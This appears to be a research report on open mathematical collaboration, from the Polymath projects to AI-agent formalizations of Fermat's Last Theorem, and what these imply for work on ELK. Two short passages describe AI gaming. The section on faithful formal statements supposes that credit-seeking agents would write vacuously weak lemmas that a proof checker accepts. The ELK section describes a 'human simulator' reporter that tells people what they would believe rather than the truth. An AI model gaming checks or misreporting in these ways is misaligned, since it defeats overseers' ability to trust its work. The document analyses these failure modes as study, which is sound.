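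Small teams have since succeeded with some of the problems that Polymath projects left unsolved. In 2019 Ryan Alweiss, Shachar Lovett, Kewen Wu and Jiapeng Zhang greatly improved the bounds for the sunflower lemma, which had been Polymath10's aim. Chris Judge and Sugata Mondal proved Polymath7's conjecture in 2020.

Open groups have also done well at checking proofs and at solving problems with known solutions. In 2010 mathematicians used the Polymath wiki to examine Vinay Deolalikar's claimed proof that P ≠ NP, and reached a strong consensus that its errors probably couldn't be fixed. Tao also ran four "mini-polymaths" on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and participants solved each problem within 48 hours. Checking Deolalikar's proof is more similar to work on ELK, where one person proposes a strategy and others try to break it.

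### Polymath8 and the gaps between primes

Yitang Zhang, a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, had published little in number theory for over a decade and worked alone. In May 2013 he proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70,000,000. Proving the twin prime conjecture would lower this bound to 2, but before Zhang nobody had unconditionally proved any finite bound.

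Zhang's proof begins with estimates of how evenly the primes are distributed. A sieve, a method of filtering the integers for primes, converts these estimates into a number *k*. The last step uses an *admissible* set of *k* integers, meaning one that misses at least one remainder on division by each prime. The set {0, 2, 6} is admissible, but {0, 2, 4} is not, because one of *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 4 is always divisible by 3. When *k* is large enough for the sieve to work, infinitely many shifted copies of the set contain at least two primes, which can't be further apart than the width of the set. Better estimates allow a smaller *k* and so a narrower set.

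Zhang had not tried to get the best possible figure. Mark Lewko soon remarked online that replacing one crude bound would lower it to 63,374,611, and Scott Morrison got it down to 59,470,640 in a blog post. Tao meant to spend only a few minutes on the problem, but he kept coming back after finding that ten minutes' work could give him the "world record", however briefly. In June the group turned the comments on Morrison's post into Polymath8.

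The work soon split among five groups. Two improved different types of distribution estimate, a third combined the estimates, a fourth used a sieve to turn the result into a value of *k*, and a fifth looked for narrow admissible sets. Tao compares this to a factory production line. Each improvement to an estimate passed through the later groups in turn, and for several weeks the bound fell daily.

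| Stage | *k* | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, May 2013 | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| First numerical improvements | 2,947,442 | 48,112,378 |
| Better choice of a function in the sieve | 34,429 | About 390,000 |
| After János Pintz's preprint, early June | 26,024 | About 280,000 |
| End of June | Under 1,000 | Under 7,000 |
| End of the first phase | 632 | 4,680 |
| James Maynard, late 2013 | 105 | 600 |
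| End of the second phase, 2014 | 50 | 246 |

Several improvements came from people who had not joined at the start. Pintz, an expert on prime gaps, contributed a sieve argument that cut *k* from about 6,000 to about 5,000. Four other specialists contributed a better version of one of Zhang's estimates. One of them, Philippe Michel, writes that without Polymath8 they would never have dared to publish such a technical improvement, and would most likely have forgotten it. Thomas Engelsma made available a database of narrow admissible sets that he had computed more than ten years earlier.

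The paper on this first phase was 163 pages long, and no participant had needed to understand all of it during the research. This was efficient, but made errors harder to catch. Emmanuel Kowalski, another of the four specialists, checked the draft line by line and found only one minor mathematical mistake, but the referees then found a few more. Kowalski warns that a paper of this length could contain serious errors if a loosely organized group wrote it without a strong leader like Tao.

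As the group was proofreading, Maynard announced a bound of 700, which he soon lowered to 600. He was an early-career researcher at Oxford who had read some of the project's posts but avoided working on anything too close to it. He returned to his earlier ideas about the sieve and found a way around the obstacle that had stopped him. His method did not need the new distribution estimates, which were the hardest part of Zhang's proof and had taken much of the group's effort.

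Maynard joined the second phase. Faster code and more powerful computers took his bound from 600 to 300. The project had lowered it to 252 by the time Green (2014) wrote *Bounded gaps between primes*, and finished at 246. The group also improved a second bound, which depends on an unproved conjecture about the distribution of primes. Maynard had reached 12, and to improve on this, the group had to raise a measure of the sieve's efficiency above 2. For weeks the measure rose slowly, from 1.845 to 1.937 to 1.951. Then, assuming a stronger form of the conjecture, the participants found a trick that let them use a wider class of functions, which raised the measure to 2.018 and lowered the bound to 8. Later refinements under the same assumption lowered it to 6, the limit of the method.

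The two largest conceptual advances came from Zhang and Maynard, each working alone, but the project did more than optimize. Tao had begun to find Maynard's method independently while leading it, so open work didn't prevent that discovery, and the second phase needed a new idea to get past 2. It seems safer to conclude only that Polymath8 gave its participants an excellent reason to keep improving Zhang's argument, and that it helped to have at least one able person doing something else. Kitcher's model predicts this benefit when some researchers stay off the popular approach.

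Andrew Sutherland, an MIT researcher who worked on the admissible sets, gives several reasons the Polymath8 problem suited an open project. It was famous enough to attract people, it had a clear goal and a number that measured progress, it split into nearly independent parts, and Tao was a very capable leader. He doesn't claim that a project needs all of these. ELK has no number that measures progress and doesn't split cleanly, so Polymath8's success is weak evidence of how an open project on ELK would go. The failed attempts on famous conjectures are probably a better guide, though they had an exact statement to prove and ELK doesn't.

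### How many people did the work?

Estimates of how many people took part in Polymath1 differ by a factor of almost six, mostly because they count different things. Nielsen counted 23 people who had made notable mathematical contributions after seven weeks. Aron reports a study that found 39 contributors and 1,228 comments. *an analysis of polymath 1* gives 133 contributors and more than 1,270 comments over 112 days. The last two can't cover the same set of comments, since 94 extra people would have written at least 94 more comments, and the totals differ by only about 40.

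Whichever number is right, a small percentage of users created most of the content, but almost all users contributed something highly influential. These findings come from *The polymath project* (Cranshaw and Kittur, 2011), the study that Aron reports. Dyer, for example, couldn't follow all the advanced arguments, so he worked on a puzzle about removing coins from a triangular grid until no triangles are left. The puzzle didn't bear on the theorem in the way he had suspected, but exploring it led him to a significant contribution to the final proof.

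Later projects followed the same pattern. Between 57 and 199 people commented on each of Polymath1, 4, 5, 8 and 15. In four of the five, the most active tenth of commenters wrote about 80% of the comments. Kloumann and colleagues found that activity was much more concentrated in the research projects than in the Olympiad problems, although dozens of people took part in both. It seems that fewer people can keep up as the mathematics gets harder.

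Gowers had expected dozens of contributors to Polymath1, but he wrote afterwards that the number settled at "a handful, all of whom I knew personally". Nielsen defends the project by pointing out that Linux was also small at first. Six months after Linus Torvalds announced it, its mailing list had 196 people, most of whom were only watching. But Linux went on to attract thousands of contributors, whereas Tao puts the number of active participants in Polymath8, four years after Polymath1, at a dozen or two. Kowalski felt that what had happened was close to a standard collaboration, except that anybody was free to join.

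On this evidence, the projects were large teams by the standards of mathematics, working in front of an audience, and "massively collaborative" is the wrong description. Openness helped the right people find the problem. Tao could have telephoned Pintz or Kowalski, who were obvious experts, but he would have been less likely to think of Sutherland, whose main expertise was elsewhere, or of a high-school teacher. A closed team that picks its members well could match most of this, but it has to know in advance which skills the problem will need.

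The audience may also have helped by joining in and prompting the regulars to write more. In the same five projects, days with twice as many active people had, on average, about 2.75 times as many comments. But an exciting result would also bring in newcomers and make the regulars write more, so we can't tell from this figure whether the newcomers caused the increase.

Leadership seems to have been essential. Cranshaw and Kittur say it played an important role in Polymath1, and Tao wrote on the polymath blog in 2009 that "engaged leadership is quite important". He told Aron that the leader need not be a top mathematician, only someone willing to put in the time and energy to keep the discussion coherent. There is little evidence for or against this, because Gowers or Tao led many of the successful projects. They also led some that failed, so a famous leader isn't enough to make a project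 succeed.

Even people with mathematical training find it hard to pick out the important comments in a Polymath discussion. Kloumann and colleagues gave applied mathematics graduate students comments from the projects and asked them to identify those that participants had marked as highlights. The students did no better than simple algorithms that used features such as wording. People who had followed the whole discussion would surely do better, but an outsider who tries to judge an open project by reading it is likely to struggle.

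### Effort and embarrassment

People worked less in Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest when others could copy them, but several Polymath8 participants were surprised by how much time they gave the project. Sutherland spent most of a summer on it, and Michel caught himself checking for new comments during a thesis defense. Participants said they were motivated by the steady fall of the bound, the chance to contribute in short bursts and the friendliness of the group. But these are the recollections of people who stayed, and others may have left because of the pace.

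Most of them also had to get used to making mistakes in front of the whole field. Gergely Harcos, a number theorist in Budapest, posted several "proofs" of an inequality that turned out to be false. Colleagues told Pace Nielsen, an untenured assistant professor, that they were impressed with his bravery. Maynard thinks it was lucky that he didn't realize how many people were reading, because it made him more willing to post ideas he hadn't thought through. Some of these ideas were useful, probably more useful than polished versions would have been a few days later.

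Some participants still worried about credit despite the group pseudonym. Pace Nielsen accepted when he joined that his time might not count toward tenure, and Maynard warned other junior researchers that hiring committees might give them little credit. When the group submitted its retrospective under the name D.H.J. Polymath, the journal asked for real names and affiliations. The arrangement suits people with secure jobs better than people who need publications to get them.

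Philosophers have also used the archive as a source. Allo, Van Bendegem and Van Kerkhove (2024), in *Polymath as an Epistemic Community*, treat it as a vast repository of mathematics in action. The archive raises the question of who in a group needs to understand the whole proof, a question that isn't visible in the finished proof. Wouter Castryck, who searched for admissible sets in Polymath8, admitted that he hadn't grasped every detail and found this uncomfortable as a coauthor.

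### After 2018

The wiki lists no numbered project after April 2018. Mathematicians kept proposing them, and Kalai (2021) announced a new list of candidates in *Polymath projects 2021*. But the format needs a leader who can give it months of work. The first phase of Polymath8 took several months of Tao's time and displaced another research project. Inverse's *Dream Teams* quotes a description of Polymath1 as "a bit of a perfect storm". Tao later turned to projects in which a proof assistant checks the contributions.

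Students have kept a version of the original format going. *CrowdMath* (2026) describes a program launched in 2016 by MIT PRIMES, a research program for high-school students, and the Art of Problem Solving, an online mathematics school. Each year it offers a few approachable but unsolved research problems, usually in combinatorics or graph theory. The dataset from its discussions labels posts by their role, such as starting the thread that led to a proof, asking a useful question or claiming a proof with a serious error. In another successor, *Polymath Plus*, Renaissance Philanthropy plans to use AI to manage discussions, contribute ideas and verify proofs.

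The more active successor to the Polymath projects may be a website whose visitors work on many different problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs the site, an index of the problems that Paul Erdős posed in more than 1,500 papers and elsewhere. On October 31, 2025, it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked open. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), credit the site with enabling many online collaborations.

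According to Sawhney and Sellke, "open" on the site roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Erdős's problems are scattered across many disorganized sources, and mathematicians have wasted effort on some that others had already solved. In one case, Sawhney eventually found the solution in a 1976 paper with a vague title. Using GPT-5, he and Sellke located existing solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved, and notable partial progress on ten more.

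A visitor to the site can contribute by finding one reference, without first reading a thousand comments. Failure on one problem doesn't hold up the rest, and nobody has to lead the whole effort. But Gowers wanted a different experiment. He told his readers in 2009 that he was interested in whether it was possible for many people to solve one problem together, "rather than lots of people to solve one problem each".

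## Computer-verified proof projects

Emmanuel Kowalski checked the Polymath8 draft line by line but missed a few mistakes. In a formal proof project, a program checks every line, and contributors can work on one lemma without understanding the rest of the proof.

### One lemma from start to finish

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open platform for this kind of work and follows one lemma through it. The lemma comes from Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the sensitivity conjecture. That proof relies on the fact that if you pick more than half of the 2ⁿ corners of an *n*-dimensional cube, at least one picked corner has √*n* or more neighbors among the others you picked.

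The lemma applies to any graph, meaning a set of points with edges between some of them. It concerns a symmetric table of numbers *A* with a row and a column for each point. Each entry is −1, 0 or 1, and it must be 0 where no edge joins the two points. The lemma is that the table's largest eigenvalue, λ, can't exceed the largest number of neighbors that any point has.

The proof is short. An eigenvector assigns a number *v*ᵢ to each point *i* so that λ*v*ᵢ is the sum of *A*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ over all points *j*. Suppose *i* is the point whose number is largest in size, and it has *d* neighbors. At most *d* terms of its sum are nonzero, and none is larger in size than *v*ᵢ, so λ is at most *d*.

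A blueprint entry would contain about this much. A person or an AI agent then writes the statement in Lean, with "sorry" in place of the proof. This already involves some choices. The formal version treats the edges as a bare relation between points instead of using the standard library's definition of a graph, because a bare relation is easier to apply to the cube. It also requires the graph to have at least one point, a condition the plain version leaves implicit. The platform accepts the statement once it compiles.

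After that, anyone can submit a proof. The file must repeat the statement exactly and contain no "sorry" or new axioms. The platform compiles the file and checks that its statement matches the original. It also accepts a proof of the negation, which removes a false lemma.

Someone can prove Huang's theorem from this lemma and three others before all four have been proved, and four strangers could prove the lemmas without reading one another's work. One of the other lemmas shows that half the eigenvalues of a particular table for the whole cube are √*n* and half are −√*n*. Another limits how far the largest eigenvalue can fall when you delete rows and columns. Together they show that any set of more than half the corners still gives an eigenvalue of at least √*n*, and the first lemma then shows that some corner has at least √*n* neighbors in the set.

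Lean's reliability depends on its kernel, a small program that checks each step in a very simple logical language. Bugs that let a kernel accept a false proof are rare but do happen, so Bolan and colleagues also ran other checkers on the Equational Theories Project.

### Four projects before the agents

Most formal proof projects start from an existing proof. Thomas Hales launched Flyspeck in 2003 to check his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. After years of work, the referees could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. The Liquid Tensor Experiment began in 2020, when Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem that he considered important and whose proof he still slightly doubted. In 2023 Terence Tao organized the formalization of a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which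 concerns sets that barely grow when you add their elements together. He and three coauthors had posted the proof only days earlier.

| Project | Who did it | Time | Starting point | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyspeck | Hales and 21 coauthors | 11 years | A proof that referees could not fully check | Certainty that it was right |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | Volunteers led by Johan Commelin | About 18 months | A proof its author slightly doubted | Certainty, and a simpler argument in one place |
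| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa | Volunteers led by Tao | Three weeks | A proof a few days old | Certainty before journal review |
| Equational Theories Project | More than 50 contributors | About seven months | No proofs | Answers that nobody knew |

These times don't measure progress in the tools very well, because the proofs differ so much in length and difficulty, and Flyspeck also had to verify a huge amount of numerical computation. But the Freiman–Ruzsa project showed that a formal check can keep up with new research when the proof is fairly short. Its participants spent much of the first few days deciding how to express Shannon entropy in Lean, and Tao manually kept the list of who had claimed which task.

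Bolan and colleagues later automated that list. A contributor claims a task by posting a comment, and a script makes sure nobody else holds it. Finished code goes through automatic checks and human review before it is added to the project. An Imperial College London project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem has adopted the method.

The first three projects could use a blueprint to divide the work because they already had a proof. Nobody can list the lemmas of an unknown proof in advance. The Equational Theories Project had no list of lemmas, but it could divide the work because its problem already consisted of millions of separate questions.

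### Twenty-two million questions

A *magma* is a set with an operation ∘ that takes any two elements and returns an element of the set. A *law* is an equation that must hold for all elements, such as *x*∘*y* = *y*∘*x*. Apart from duplicates, 4,694 laws use the operation at most four times. For every ordered pair of different laws, the project asked whether each magma that satisfies the first law must also satisfy the second. That gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

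To show that the answer is no, a participant needs only one magma. Take the law *x* = *y*∘(((*x*∘*y*)∘*x*)∘*y*), and ask whether it forces *x*∘*x* = *x*. Let the set be the remainders 0 to 10 on division by 11, and let *x*∘*y* = *x* + 7*y*. Working outward from the innermost bracket:

- *x*∘*y* = *x* + 7*y*
- (*x*∘*y*)∘*x* = 8*x* + 7*y*
- ((*x*∘*y*)∘*x*)∘*y* = 8*x* + 14*y*, which is 8*x* + 3*y*
- *y*∘(8*x* + 3*y*) = 56*x* + 22*y*, which is *x*

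So the first law holds. But 1∘1 = 8, so the second one fails.

Computers can search for such examples in bulk. A search of all 4.3 billion magmas with two to four elements took 165 hours of processor time. It found 524 magmas that together settled 13,632,566 of the questions, or 62% of the total. There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ magmas with five elements, too many to search the same way, so participants turned to special families, such as the linear one in the example.

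Each true implication needs a proof. About 37% of the implications are true, but most follow from others. If law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Only 10,657 implications therefore needed a direct proof. People wrote a very small number of these by hand, and automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by applying logical rules, could find a complete set very quickly. Some participants had hoped that language models would write many of the proofs, but the provers did much better than the models available to the public at the time. The project used language models mostly to help write its visualization software.

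People settled almost none of the questions themselves, and their work mattered most on the hard ones left over. Standard methods all failed on perhaps two dozen of the false implications, and each of these needed its own delicate construction. The hardest case was showing that law 1729 does not imply law 817, which took several months. Several contributors wrote the Lean proof, which is just over 4,000 lines long.

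The project began in September 2024 and reached its main goal on April 14, 2025. Participants also asked the same questions about finite magmas only, and settled all of them except whether law 677 implies law 255 and the mirror image of that question. They suspect it doesn't, but had no proof either way when they published their paper in December 2025.

Even here, Lean did not check every answer. Compiling 22 million theorems would have taken too long, so the participants formalized the 10,657 positive results and 586,925 negative ones, less than 3% of the total. Ordinary programs outside Lean work out the rest. These programs apply simple rules, but a bug in one could still give a wrong answer.

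### What the participants would repeat, and what they regret

Bolan and colleagues credit much of the success to the problem itself, which had an exact goal and a running count of what remained. A person could work on a few implications with one technique and ignore the rest. Little of the work required advanced mathematics. The implications also varied widely in difficulty, so an idea that failed on a hard one often settled some easier ones, and the group built up methods for the remaining cases. Andrew Sutherland gave similar reasons for Polymath8's success, although its participants had to know far more mathematics.

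They also credit their openness to new methods. For example, someone who joined later brought a useful theory that the first participants hadn't known. Many of the informal proofs people posted contained serious errors, which Lean kept out of the final result.

Their regrets are mostly about management. The project started with too few maintainers, the people who review code and keep the system running. Participants developed a theory of free magmas before they noticed that Mathlib, Lean's main library, already had one, and by then switching didn't seem worth the effort. Bolan and colleagues advise future organizers to have a team of maintainers in place before inviting the public. They compare maintainers, who also help newcomers, create tasks, review definitions and repair scripts, to the senior scientists on a large laboratory experiment. So a proof checker removes one of the jobs that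 Gowers and Tao did in the Polymath projects, but leaves most of the others.

Using automated provers early may also have led participants to miss more interesting proofs that people could read. For law 854, they developed a sophisticated theory before finding finite counterexamples that made it unnecessary. Had they found the counterexamples first, nobody would have developed the theory. The order matters little if the aim is to fill in a table, but it could matter a lot for a problem like ELK, where researchers are looking for a concept more than for a list of answers.

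After the project ended, *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026) used the same tools to study laws for associative operations, a direction that Bolan and colleagues had suggested.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof appeared in 1995. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project to formalize it, with five years of funding. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents finished a formal proof in 11 days.

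Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, over five times the size of Mathlib, and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The only human mathematical input was occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as which theorem to finish next. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

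The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, which Peng's group at Columbia University had developed. Prove2Me keeps a shared graph of statements, so an agent can look up which unproved pieces are ready to work on. Before the agents tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true as written, which caught several false statements early. The agents' needs were similar to those of the volunteers on the Equational Theories Project, who also needed a list of open tasks and somebody to review the statements.

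In November, a larger team of 1,000 agents repeated the job. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, gave the agents general-purpose tools and a shared database instead of Prove2Me. One agent led the other 999, and no researcher steered them. They finished in 28.7 hours, with a third as much output as the earlier team and a proof one-seventh as long.

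The larger team may not be the only reason for the ninefold gain in speed, because the November agents also ran on a newer model and started with more material. They received 59 milestones to aim for, the definitions those milestones use, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The experiment does show that a thousand agents can work on one proof without interfering with one another as the August agents did at first.

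The first run produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, so the second produced about two billion. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, the second run's output would cost about $80,000, not counting input tokens or the cost of running the agents' machines. Employing one specialist for a year might cost roughly the same.

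Neither run produced a new theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a lot about formalization. He expects such techniques to root out errors in published work and reduce referees' workload. Formal checking can also take place during discovery. Anthropic reports that Claude often formalizes parts of a new proof while looking for the rest, apparently to test whether it is on the right track, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November came in Lean from the start.

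### A 15,000-page proof in 24 days

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles. Because the proof is so long and scattered, Remmert and Waldecker use it in *Big mathematics* to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics. A member of the Lean community (2024) suggested on its chat forum that formalizing the proof should become a standard challenge for AI, because "it would be hopeless trying to get humans to do it".

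Fifteen people had spent six years formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem, an early step in the classification of finite simple groups. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (Han, 2026) describes a Chinese-led team whose AI workflow formalized that theorem and three more in about seven months. Running independent tasks in parallel made the workflow 4.2 times faster. In early September, a member of the team thought formalizing the full classification was still a very long way off.

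Less than two months later, the company Axiom Math released a formalization of the entire classification. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, most of them engineers. They gave the agents an initial blueprint, so this project again started from a known proof that people could divide in advance.

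Most of the problems found in the published proof were misprints or missing conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the proof. The theorem is true, but its published proof was wrong (Cook 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). The team had to find another route and proved a new result in group theory along the way. Checking a known proof can therefore require some discovery, especially when the proof is long and few people have read all of it.

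These runs weaken one argument for open projects. Before 2026, formalizing a proof took so much work that organizers needed volunteers. Now a company can do it with a small staff and its own agents, and publish at the end. But the Fermat run depended heavily on earlier open work. It built on Mathlib, and the agents adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and another public one. Open projects may also remain practical for people without a company's budget. In three days, Anthropic researchers used Prove2Me and three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, on writing odd numbers as sums of three primes.

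### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues' Prove2Me paper cites an audit in which an automatic judge found only about 43% of proved statements faithful to the original mathematics.

Mistakes that make a formal statement too strong are much easier to catch than mistakes that make it too weak. Suppose the person formalizing the lemma about eigenvalues forgets to require a 0 where no edge joins two points. The statement is then false, since it would allow a table full of 1s for a graph with no edges. Nobody can prove it, so it holds up the project until somebody disproves it. If the person instead adds a condition that no table can meet, such as entries that are both at most 1 and greater than 1, the statement is true only because it applies to nothing, and the proof checker accepts a one-line proof.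 Agents that earn credit for accepted proofs would have a strong incentive to write statements that are too weak.

Prove2Me limits what people have to read. Before a project opens, a person must confirm its main goal, the definitions behind it and the milestone lemmas. Agents can then add as many intermediate lemmas as they like, because a useless lemma can't help prove the goal. For people who can't read Lean, a separate agent that sees only the code translates it back into ordinary mathematics, which the person compares with the original. In one example, the translation showed that a statement also covered the case *n* = 0.

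How well this works depends on the goal. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line using only whole numbers, and a program confirmed that the agents' version matched the one in Mathlib. The statement of the classification takes more care because it involves 26 exceptional groups and many infinite families, and a reader has to check that each is defined correctly. Still, mathematicians have agreed on those definitions for decades.

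### What a formal version of ELK would need

A formal version of ELK would have to start by proposing a definition of what an AI knows. A simple attempt is to say that the predictor *knows* whether the diamond is in the vault if some weighted sum of the numbers in its internal state is above a threshold exactly when the diamond is there. The goal is then to prove that whenever the predictor knows the answer, the reporter gives it.

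Now suppose the predictor stores the answer in two bits, and the diamond is in the vault exactly when the bits differ. No weighted sum works, because each bit alone would have to push the sum above the threshold, while both together and neither would have to leave it at or below. Under the definition, the predictor therefore doesn't know where the diamond is, so the theorem requires nothing of the reporter. The human simulator, which reports what people would believe from the footage, satisfies the theorem, and Lean would accept the proof.

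Allowing any function of the predictor's state, instead of only a weighted sum, causes the opposite problem. If the state contains the product of two huge primes, some function of the state gives the primes, so the predictor would count as knowing them even if it could never work them out. No computationally feasible reporter could meet that standard. A good definition has to fall somewhere between the two, and neither a proof checker nor a thousand agents can determine where.

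Lean could still help test definitions. Researchers could write down a candidate definition and some small artificial predictors, such as the one with two bits, and ask people or agents to prove that the definition rules out the known bad reporters. These tasks could be stated, checked and divided up, so strangers could share them. A definition that failed any of them would need repair, but even one that passed them all could fail on a case nobody had thought of, as a strategy can in the Alignment Research Center's builder–breaker game.

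Even with a good definition, a theorem about reporters in general holds for a particular trained network only if the network meets the theorem's assumptions. For example, if the theorem assumes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, someone has to show that the real predictor does.

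## Solitary and closed work in mathematics

Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, are the usual examples of what one person can achieve by working alone for years. Both relied on decades of published work by others, and both needed other mathematicians to check their proofs.

### Wiles

Wiles began in 1986, after Ken Ribet proved a theorem that gave him a way to approach the problem. Suppose that *a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ = *c*ᵖ for some prime *p* of at least 5. Gerhard Frey had suggested studying the elliptic curve *y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*ᵖ)(*x* + *b*ᵖ), and Ribet proved that this curve could not be *modular*. A curve is modular if the number of solutions it has modulo each prime matches the coefficients of a highly symmetric function called a modular form. But an older conjecture held that every elliptic curve is modular. If Wiles could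 prove it for a class of curves large enough to include Frey's, then Frey's curve could not exist, and neither could the solution it came from.

Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem at home in Princeton for seven years and told almost nobody, because he thought spectators would ruin his concentration. He still read papers and went to conferences. At a 1991 conference, his former supervisor John Coates told him about a new method by Matthias Flach, and Wiles built the core of his argument on it.

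In early 1993 Andrew Wiles, who had been working on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret, told one colleague, Nick Katz, and explained part of the proof to him in a graduate course. The students, who didn't know what the calculations were for, dropped out, and Katz noticed nothing wrong. Wiles announced the proof in Cambridge that June, and a journal sent the manuscript to six referees, including Katz. Katz went through his chapter line by line and asked Wiles about every step he couldn't follow. One of his questions exposed a gap in the method Wiles had already explained to him in the course.

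Wiles didn't release the manuscript, and he didn't publicly acknowledge the problem until December. His former student Richard Taylor joined him in January 1994. That September, when they were close to giving up, Wiles saw that the reason Flach's method failed was what he needed to revive an approach he had dropped three years earlier. The proof appeared in 1995 as two papers, one of them written with Taylor.

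Wiles said that secrecy helped him concentrate. It also meant that nobody read a written version of the argument until he had announced the result. A few more readers in 1992 might have caught the gap sooner, but they might also have finished the proof before him.

### Perelman

The Poincaré conjecture states that a closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point is, topologically, a sphere. In 1982 Richard Hamilton began publishing a way to attack such questions. He let the space change shape according to an equation called the Ricci flow,

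∂*g*/∂*t* = −2 Ric(*g*)

where *g* describes distances in the space and Ric(*g*) its curvature. The flow evens out curvature, much as heat spreads through metal, so a lumpy sphere should become round. But parts of the space can pinch into thin necks first. Hamilton planned to cut the necks and let the flow continue, but he couldn't rule out some kinds of pinching that would have spoiled the plan.

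Perelman solved this problem in St. Petersburg, working mostly alone from 1995, though not entirely by choice. By his own later account, he wrote to Hamilton in 1996 hoping to collaborate and got no answer.

Perelman posted the first of his three papers online in November 2002 and the other two in 2003. They came to about 70 dense pages, and he never sent any of them to a journal. He lectured on them in the United States and answered questions, but others did most of the checking. Three pairs of mathematicians wrote out the details and finished in 2006, one pair in a book of about 500 pages. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, who posted their notes online as they worked, found some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but Perelman's own methods could repair them all.

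Perelman and Wiles both worked in private, but anyone could check Perelman's first paper for mistakes from the day he posted it, while few people could check Wiles's proof until he had repaired it. The advantages of working alone therefore don't justify keeping a finished draft private.

### The attempts nobody hears about

Wiles, Perelman and Yitang Zhang, who worked alone on prime gaps, are weaker evidence for solitary work than they seem, because we know of them only because they succeeded. A mathematician who works alone for seven years and fails has no reason to announce it.

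Suppose 200 mathematicians each work secretly on a famous problem, and each has a 2% chance of solving it. Another 200 people form ten open projects of 20, and each project has a 20% chance. On average, the secret workers produce four solutions and the open projects two. Anyone who later counts the known cases finds four secret successes and no secret failures, but two open successes and eight open failures, so secret work appears never to fail. In fact, an open project was ten times as likely to succeed as a secret worker, though secret work produced twice as many solutions per person. Nobody can learn either fact from the known cases, because the number of people who tried in secret is unknown.

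Some failed attempts become public because the people involved thought they had succeeded. Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Other failed attempts become public because they produced something else. In August 2026, Anthropic published a result that Claude had found while trying and failing to prove the same hypothesis. The company would have had little reason to mention the attempt if it had produced nothing of interest.

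Case histories can show that something is possible. Wiles's shows that one person can spend seven years on a problem of this size and nearly finish it, but a funder can't infer from it what fraction of such people succeed.

### Three proofs from 2026

In the fall of 2026, companies using AI solved several famous problems out of public view.

| | Unique Games Conjecture | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Riemann hypothesis |
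|---|---|---|---|
| Who worked on it | OpenAI, with an internal model | David Turturean and Jim Halverson of the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), with an unreleased Anthropic model | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, with Claude |
| Release | October 6 | November 6 | November 20 |
| What they released | A paper and a Lean proof | A paper and a Lean proof | A four-page note and a Lean proof, but no paper |
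| How far people understood it at first | Hardly at all | Four specialists had read it and were writing an exposition | A mathematician began a guide within a day |

A unique game is a set of constraints on pairs of variables, in which each value of one variable allows exactly one value of the other. The unique games conjecture is that, assuming P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can distinguish games where you can satisfy nearly all the constraints from games where you can satisfy hardly any. OpenAI began training its model on August 28, and by September 21 the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results it released in October came from one prompt to one agent,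 so those results, at least, didn't need a large team of agents.

OpenAI's work on the Unique Games Conjecture didn't stay secret. On September 11, friends began texting Dor Minzer, an MIT expert on the conjecture, that the company had a proof and that he should publish any results of his own now. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result before the company's announcement. Rumors of a proof push researchers to hurry, but they can't learn from the proof until they can read it.

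OpenAI released the proof with 371 other results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that almost nobody understood any of them yet, although Lean had accepted this proof and some of the others. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She had to ask OpenAI's Astra model what one central construction achieved, and the model combined claims from all over the paper to answer.

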